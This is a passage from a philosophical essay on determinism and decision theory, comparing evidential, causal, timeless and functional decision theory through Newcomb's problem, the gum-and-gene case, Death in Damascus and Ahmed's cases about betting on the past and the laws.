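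This is a good reason to doubt that Laplace's intelligence could exist inside the world, but the box example doesn't depend on it. Someone in a closed room with the box could easily know enough about it to say what it will do after any input. She would still fail to predict it correctly if she had to enter her prediction as the input.

### What the box shows about an open future

The box shows that an event can be determined even if a particular predictor can't correctly announce it. It therefore doesn't support the view that the future is undetermined. It also doesn't show that the future changes. If somebody enters "green" and the box flashes red, the prediction was just mistaken.

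People can defy predictions in the same way. If somebody tells an engineer that she will open the gates at noon, she may stubbornly leave them shut, and determinism doesn't prevent this. The physicist Seth Lloyd has suggested that we think we are free because we generally can't find out what we will decide any faster than by deciding. Ismael thinks this misses the point, because even if a quick simulation told the engineer what she was going to decide, she could read the result and do the opposite.

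Ismael thinks people fear determinism largely because it seems to take this ability away. If so, the box should reassure them, since it can defy any prediction that someone enters. But it may not reassure them much, because nobody would call the box free.

Ismael makes a stronger claim in a later essay, *Rethinking Time and Determinism*. She argues that in a relativistic world, the past of any particular place and time does not determine its future. She counts as "past" only events that could have affected that place by then. Many other events help determine what will happen to us but are too far away for light to have travelled between them and us in either direction. Relativity gives no absolute answer to whether these events have happened yet, so she thinks it is wrong to say that everything needed to fix tomorrow is "already" in place.

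Like Yudkowsky, she thinks people mistakenly see the future as already settled because they imagine looking at the whole of time from outside. She does not deny that there is only one Saturday, and she accepts that the laws may be deterministic for the world as a whole. She also accepts that "what will be, will be", but only as a tautology.

Her argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that events here and now have already fixed what will happen on Saturday. It seems less effective against van Inwagen's consequence argument, which begins with the complete state of the world before anyone was born. That state may include events so distant that their light won't reach the valley until Friday. But the engineers can't affect those events any more than nearer ones, so they still seem to have no choice about them.

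## Whether a choice must change something: Newcomb's problem

The contrary gatekeeper can prove a forecaster wrong because he hears her forecast. A predictor who keeps her prediction secret avoids this problem. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about how to choose when such a predictor has already acted on her prediction of your choice, and Yudkowsky thinks one side relies on the mistaken idea that choices change things.

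The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues. A predictor offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. You may take both boxes or only box B. Yesterday the predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. She is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and nobody will touch the boxes again before you choose.

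### Two ways of calculating

Evidential decision theorists treat your choice as evidence about what the predictor did. They conditionalize on each option and recommend the one you would be gladdest to learn you had chosen:

- Only box B: (0.99 × $1,000,000) + (0.01 × $0) = $990,000
- Both boxes: (0.99 × $1,000) + (0.01 × $1,001,000) = $11,000

The predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for people who take one box to get more money, on average, than people who take both.

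Causal decision theorists count only what depends causally on your choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts with dependence that is merely evidential. The contents of box B don't depend causally on it, so your credence that the box is full, *q*, is the same in both calculations:

- Only box B: *q* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: (*q* × $1,000,000) + $1,000

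Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. This calculation uses imaging instead of conditionalizing, much as the forecaster did when a minister gave an order about the gates without knowing anything about the snow.

People who take only box B nearly always leave with a million dollars, and people who take both boxes nearly always leave with a thousand. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. The people who took both boxes usually faced an empty box B, so the thousand dollars they got was all the money available to them.

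Causal decision theorists have a better example of their own. Yudkowsky tells it about a gene that makes people both likely to chew gum and likely to die of throat abscesses:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Doesn't have it | 8% die | 11% die |

Gum protects everyone, but most people who chew it have the gene, so chewing is bad news because it is a sign that you have it. It would be silly to give up gum for that reason. David Lewis called this sort of reasoning "managing the news". Some evidential decision theorists reply that they would chew the gum too, but their defence is usually thought to commit them to taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

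### The argument about change

People who recommend taking both boxes often say that nothing you do now can change what is in box B. Yudkowsky's objection comes to four steps:

1. The case for taking both boxes is that your choice can't change the contents of box B.
2. No choice changes any outcome, including future ones.
3. People are still right to choose with future outcomes in mind.
4. So the fact that you can't change something is no reason to ignore it when you choose, and it can't be what distinguishes box B from the future.

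Most people who think carefully about dated events, other than mutable futurists, should accept the second step, and anyone who rejects the lazy argument should accept the third. The argument therefore succeeds if the first step fairly describes the case for taking both boxes.

In 1974 Martin Gardner published a version that seems to make the point about change clearer. Box B is transparent and contains a piece of paper with a large whole number on it. You will receive $1,000,000 if the number is prime, but you can't find out whether it is. The predictor chose a prime number only if she predicted that you would leave box A. Gardner thought it obvious that you can't change a number from prime to composite by an act of will.

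Yudkowsky agrees, but replies that "nothing we do can possibly change our own decisions" either. Given exactly what you believe and how you decide, your decision is as definite as the result of testing whether a number is prime, but it is still your decision.

This answers Gardner's remark about change, but his version raises another difficulty. Suppose the number in front of you is composite and you take both boxes. What would have happened if you had taken only box B? That number could not have been prime. The predictor could have written a different number, but you can see which one she wrote. Anyone who recommends taking one box has to explain which of these to imagine, though the first is impossible and the second appears false.

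### What causal decision theorists need

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) start from the idea that someone making a decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. In Newcomb's problem, this gives an argument for taking both boxes that doesn't mention change. Whether box B is full or empty, its contents would be the same whichever option you took, so you would get $1,000 more by taking both.

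Causal decision theorists can also distinguish box B from the river town on Saturday. Neither can change, but the town's state depended causally on what the engineers did, whereas the contents of box B don't depend causally on what you do.

Writers on this side sometimes talk of change. In a letter to Lewis, Stalnaker (1980) wrote that someone who takes both boxes and misses the million has no reason to wish she had chosen differently, because she "could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts". But we can make the same point without the word "changed" by saying that the odds would have been different and the facts the same.

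Yudkowsky notes that James Joyce's version of causal decision theory uses only counterfactuals, and writes that his own theory differs mainly in the probabilities it assigns to those counterfactuals. So his argument works against someone who says only that the money is already there or it isn't, but it doesn't refute causal decision theory.

Causal decision theorists can make a similar accusation against their opponents. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow imagines two boxes, Lefty and Righty, which always contain the same amount. A perfect predictor put $100 in each if she predicted that you would take Lefty, and $10 in each if she predicted Righty. An evidential decision theorist would pay up to $90 for the right to take Lefty. A friend who could see into the boxes would think he was wasting money, since Righty holds just as much. Gallow argues that people confuse control over what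 to believe with control over what is the case, which is very close to confusing beliefs about the world with the world itself.

An opponent can answer that you have to choose from your own point of view, not the friend's. The friend would advise everyone to take both boxes, and nearly everyone who followed the advice would leave with $1,000.

### Knowing the future before you choose

Gallow defends causal decision theory even though he assumes that facts about the future are as fixed as facts about the past. His paper is about foreknowledge, which he defines as knowledge of the future that is caused by future events. He imagines getting it from a reliable oracle.

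Suppose somebody offers you a bet on a fair coin that she has not yet tossed. It costs $50 and pays $150 if the coin lands heads. The oracle tells you that it will land tails. If you worked out the value of betting from the chances alone, you would get

(0.5 × $100) − (0.5 × $50) = $25

and you would take a bet that you know you will lose. Gallow avoids this by requiring that anything causally independent of your choice would be the same whatever you chose. That includes how the coin will land, so betting would lose you $50.

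He therefore treats a coin that hasn't landed just as he treats money that the predictor put in a box yesterday. He distinguishes what depends causally on a choice from what doesn't, and the second group includes some of the future as well as the past. This is good evidence that a causal decision theorist doesn't have to think of the future as changeable.

In another of Gallow's cases, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on either gift, and the oracle says that the gift you put it on contains the toy. Many people would want to put it on their own gift, but Gallow thinks you have no reason to, because the sticker doesn't affect what Santa did.

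Christopher Hitchcock's decision theory gives the more tempting answer because it takes the same two steps as Gallow's, in the opposite order. Gallow first conditionalizes on the oracle's news that the gift with the sticker has the toy, and then images on where you put the sticker. If your credence that the toy is yours started at 0.5 and you were equally likely to choose either gift, that credence is still 0.5 wherever you put the sticker. Hitchcock first images on your putting the sticker on your own gift and then conditionalizes on the news, which makes it certain that the toy is yours. Both can accept that Santa's choice never changes, but they disagree about whether to keep the oracle's news in mind when imagining a different choice.

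### What timeless decision theory adds

Yudkowsky needs a further premise about counterfactuals to justify taking one box, and his timeless decision theory supplies it. According to this theory, when you consider choosing differently, you should imagine that the computation that produces your choice has a different result everywhere it is carried out. The predictor makes her prediction by running the same computation, or one whose result matches it. If your computation had led you to take one box today, hers would have led her to predict that yesterday, and box B would be full.

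The theory also covers imperfect predictors. Suppose the predictor reproduces your reasoning correctly 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, which makes her right 99% of the time. Taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, as in the evidential calculation. But in the gum case, the gene is not a copy of your reasoning and would be the same if you decided differently, so under this theory you should chew the gum.

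| | Newcomb's boxes | Gum |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory, in its simple form | Take one | Avoid |
| Causal decision theory | Take both | Chew |
| Timeless decision theory | Take one | Chew |

Yudkowsky argues that Newcomb's problem differs from the chewing-gum problem. Even a causal decision theorist would commit to taking one box if he could do so before the predictor acted, because his commitment would affect her prediction. He would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum. This shows that a person can benefit from being someone who takes one box, but not that taking one box is the better choice for somebody who has made no such commitment and faces a box the predictor has already filled or left empty.

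Yudkowsky also thinks his counterfactuals are easier to test. If a timeless decision theorist tries taking both boxes once, out of curiosity, she gets the $1,000 she expected. A causal decision theorist who tries taking only box B has to change his prediction about what it contains. But he can propose another test, in which some force unknown to the predictor presses the button for "only box B". Somebody the predictor expected to take both boxes would then get nothing. Yudkowsky admits that observation can't settle the dispute, since the theories differ about acts that nobody performs, and each can correctly predict the results of the act that somebody does perform.

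His preference for the naturalistic view doesn't settle the question either. Someone who thinks of herself as part of the physical world should recognise that her choice and the prediction have a common origin, but she can still ask why that should matter to her choice.

Ordinary English gives no clear answer. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that people understand sentences such as "If I had got up at 6am, I would have gone to bed at 10pm", in which an earlier event differs because a later one does. Gibbard and Harper can stipulate a kind of "if" that excludes such reasoning, but they then need to explain why a chooser should use it, and Yudkowsky needs to do the same for his. The real disagreement seems to be about which kind a chooser should use.

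### Identical copies and the past

The case for Yudkowsky's premise is strongest when there is no predictor. Suppose you are a deterministic computer program, and somebody runs an exact copy of you in a distant room. You and the copy get the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000, and each cares only about its own money.

By the causal calculation, you should keep the $1,000, because you would be $1,000 better off whatever your copy did. If you began 99% sure that your copy would keep its money, you would value sending at only 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000, even though you would be certain to receive $1,000,000 if you sent. The calculation gives weight to outcomes in which one copy sends and the other keeps, which can't happen unless something malfunctions.

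A shared procedure determines what both programs do, just as two pocket calculators both show 56 when people enter 7 × 8, although neither controls the other. You can therefore say "if I send, my copy sent too" without supposing that anything travels backwards in time. You could also say that you control your copy, and even the past if the copy acted yesterday, though this wouldn't mean changing yesterday. Some people who recommend sending think it misleading to say that you control the copy.

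Causal decision theorists can accept this description and still insist that sending brings you no money. But they have to recommend it based on outcomes they know are impossible.

### Which impossibilities to imagine

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a successor to timeless decision theory. Soares defends the new theory in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He points out that a deterministic chooser considers several options but can take only one, so every decision theory involves imagining impossible things, and the question is which ones to imagine.

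His main example is an old problem in which Death has predicted whether you will go to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting for you there. Gallow shows that if the predictions are perfect, the value a causal decision theorist assigns to going to Aleppo equals her credence that she will go to Damascus, and vice versa. The more she expects to go to one city, the better the other looks. Soares objects that her theory makes her imagine escaping when she knows she can't. He would stay in Damascus and save himself the journey. Gallow agrees that this instability is a problem for causal decision theory, but thinks its advice is partly right, because Death is waiting in only one city and the other would be safe.

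Soares describes deciding as making bad outcomes inconsistent, another description that doesn't say a choice changes anything. Suppose you can take $1 or $100, and somebody tells you that you will take the $100 only if a cosmic ray has hit your brain, in which case you will need $1,000 of treatment. An evidential decision theorist takes the $1. A causal or functional decision theorist takes the $100, which shows that what she was told was false.

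His theory is harder to accept when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Soares would take only box B even if he could see the million inside it, because he wants to be the sort of person for whom the predictor fills the box. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls the theory's recommendations in cases like this "insane". He also asks why an agent should suppose something mathematically false about the output of her own decision procedure, when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option. Gardner's version raises the same difficulty. In the MIRI exchange, Soares acknowledges that he and his colleagues have no general method for working out what would follow from a mathematically false supposition.

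### Betting on the past and on the laws

Arif Ahmed argues that causal decision theory has trouble with determinism even without predictors or copies. Schwarz discusses two of his cases in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*. In both, you have strong evidence that a certain deterministic system, S, gives the true laws of nature, and you must raise or lower your hand. Let DL be the claim that the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with S, implies that you will lower your hand.

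In the first case, you very much want DL to be true, and you would also slightly enjoy raising your hand. Ahmed thinks it is obvious that you should lower it, since you can then be confident that DL is true. A causal decision theorist would raise it, because nothing you do now affects what the world was like 10,000 years ago. Schwarz leans towards raising it too, because DL seems to him like a favourable prediction in Newcomb's problem.

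He thinks Ahmed's first description of the case makes lowering your hand look better than it is. In that description, you bet on whether the past is such that it *causes* you to lower your hand, but you can make that false by raising your hand. The case also changes if somebody settles the bet by watching your hand, because the payment then depends on what you do now.

Yudkowsky's premise doesn't clearly settle this case. Nobody was carrying out your decision procedure 10,000 years ago, which suggests treating DL like the gene for chewing gum. But if S is true, the state of the world then implies what your procedure will produce.

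In the second case, you affirm S by raising your hand and deny it by lowering it, and you want to say something true. Since you have strong evidence for S, you should surely affirm it. But a causal decision theorist might reason:

- If DL is true, raising your hand would mean that S is false, so you would certainly be affirming a falsehood. Lowering it would give you at least a small chance of being right.
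- If DL is false, lowering your hand would mean that S is false, so you would certainly be right to deny it. Raising it would only probably be right.

Lowering your hand has the better outcome whether or not DL is true, and you have no control over whether it is. Schwarz considers this the real challenge to causal decision theory. In *Decision-making under determinism*, he explains how the problem arises. Neither the distant past nor the laws are under your causal control, so it seems that both should stay the same when you imagine choosing differently. But if determinism is true, together they imply what you will choose, so at least one of them must be different in the imagined case.

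Philosophers have replied in several ways:

- Cian Dorr argues that the distant past would have been different if you had chosen differently. This gives Ahmed's answer in both cases, but Schwarz objects that lowering your hand in the first case would then look worthwhile although it brought about nothing good.
- Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame the standard account of counterfactuals, on which the laws would be different if you did otherwise. One of their remedies is to add impossible worlds, in which the laws hold and you act otherwise anyway.
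- Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, offers an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different.
- Schwarz is tempted to say that there is no fact about what you should do in either case, because it isn't defined what you are supposing when you imagine acting otherwise.

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga argues that the difficulty is more general. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, takes him to claim that no single way of supposing an act can lead you both to affirm the well-supported laws and to take both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on those laws. Fusco tries to avoid this conclusion by treating the laws as predictors and letting an option's value depend on what you expect to choose. She rejects Elga's assumption that a causal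 decision theorist must use counterfactual rather than evidential suppositions in both problems.
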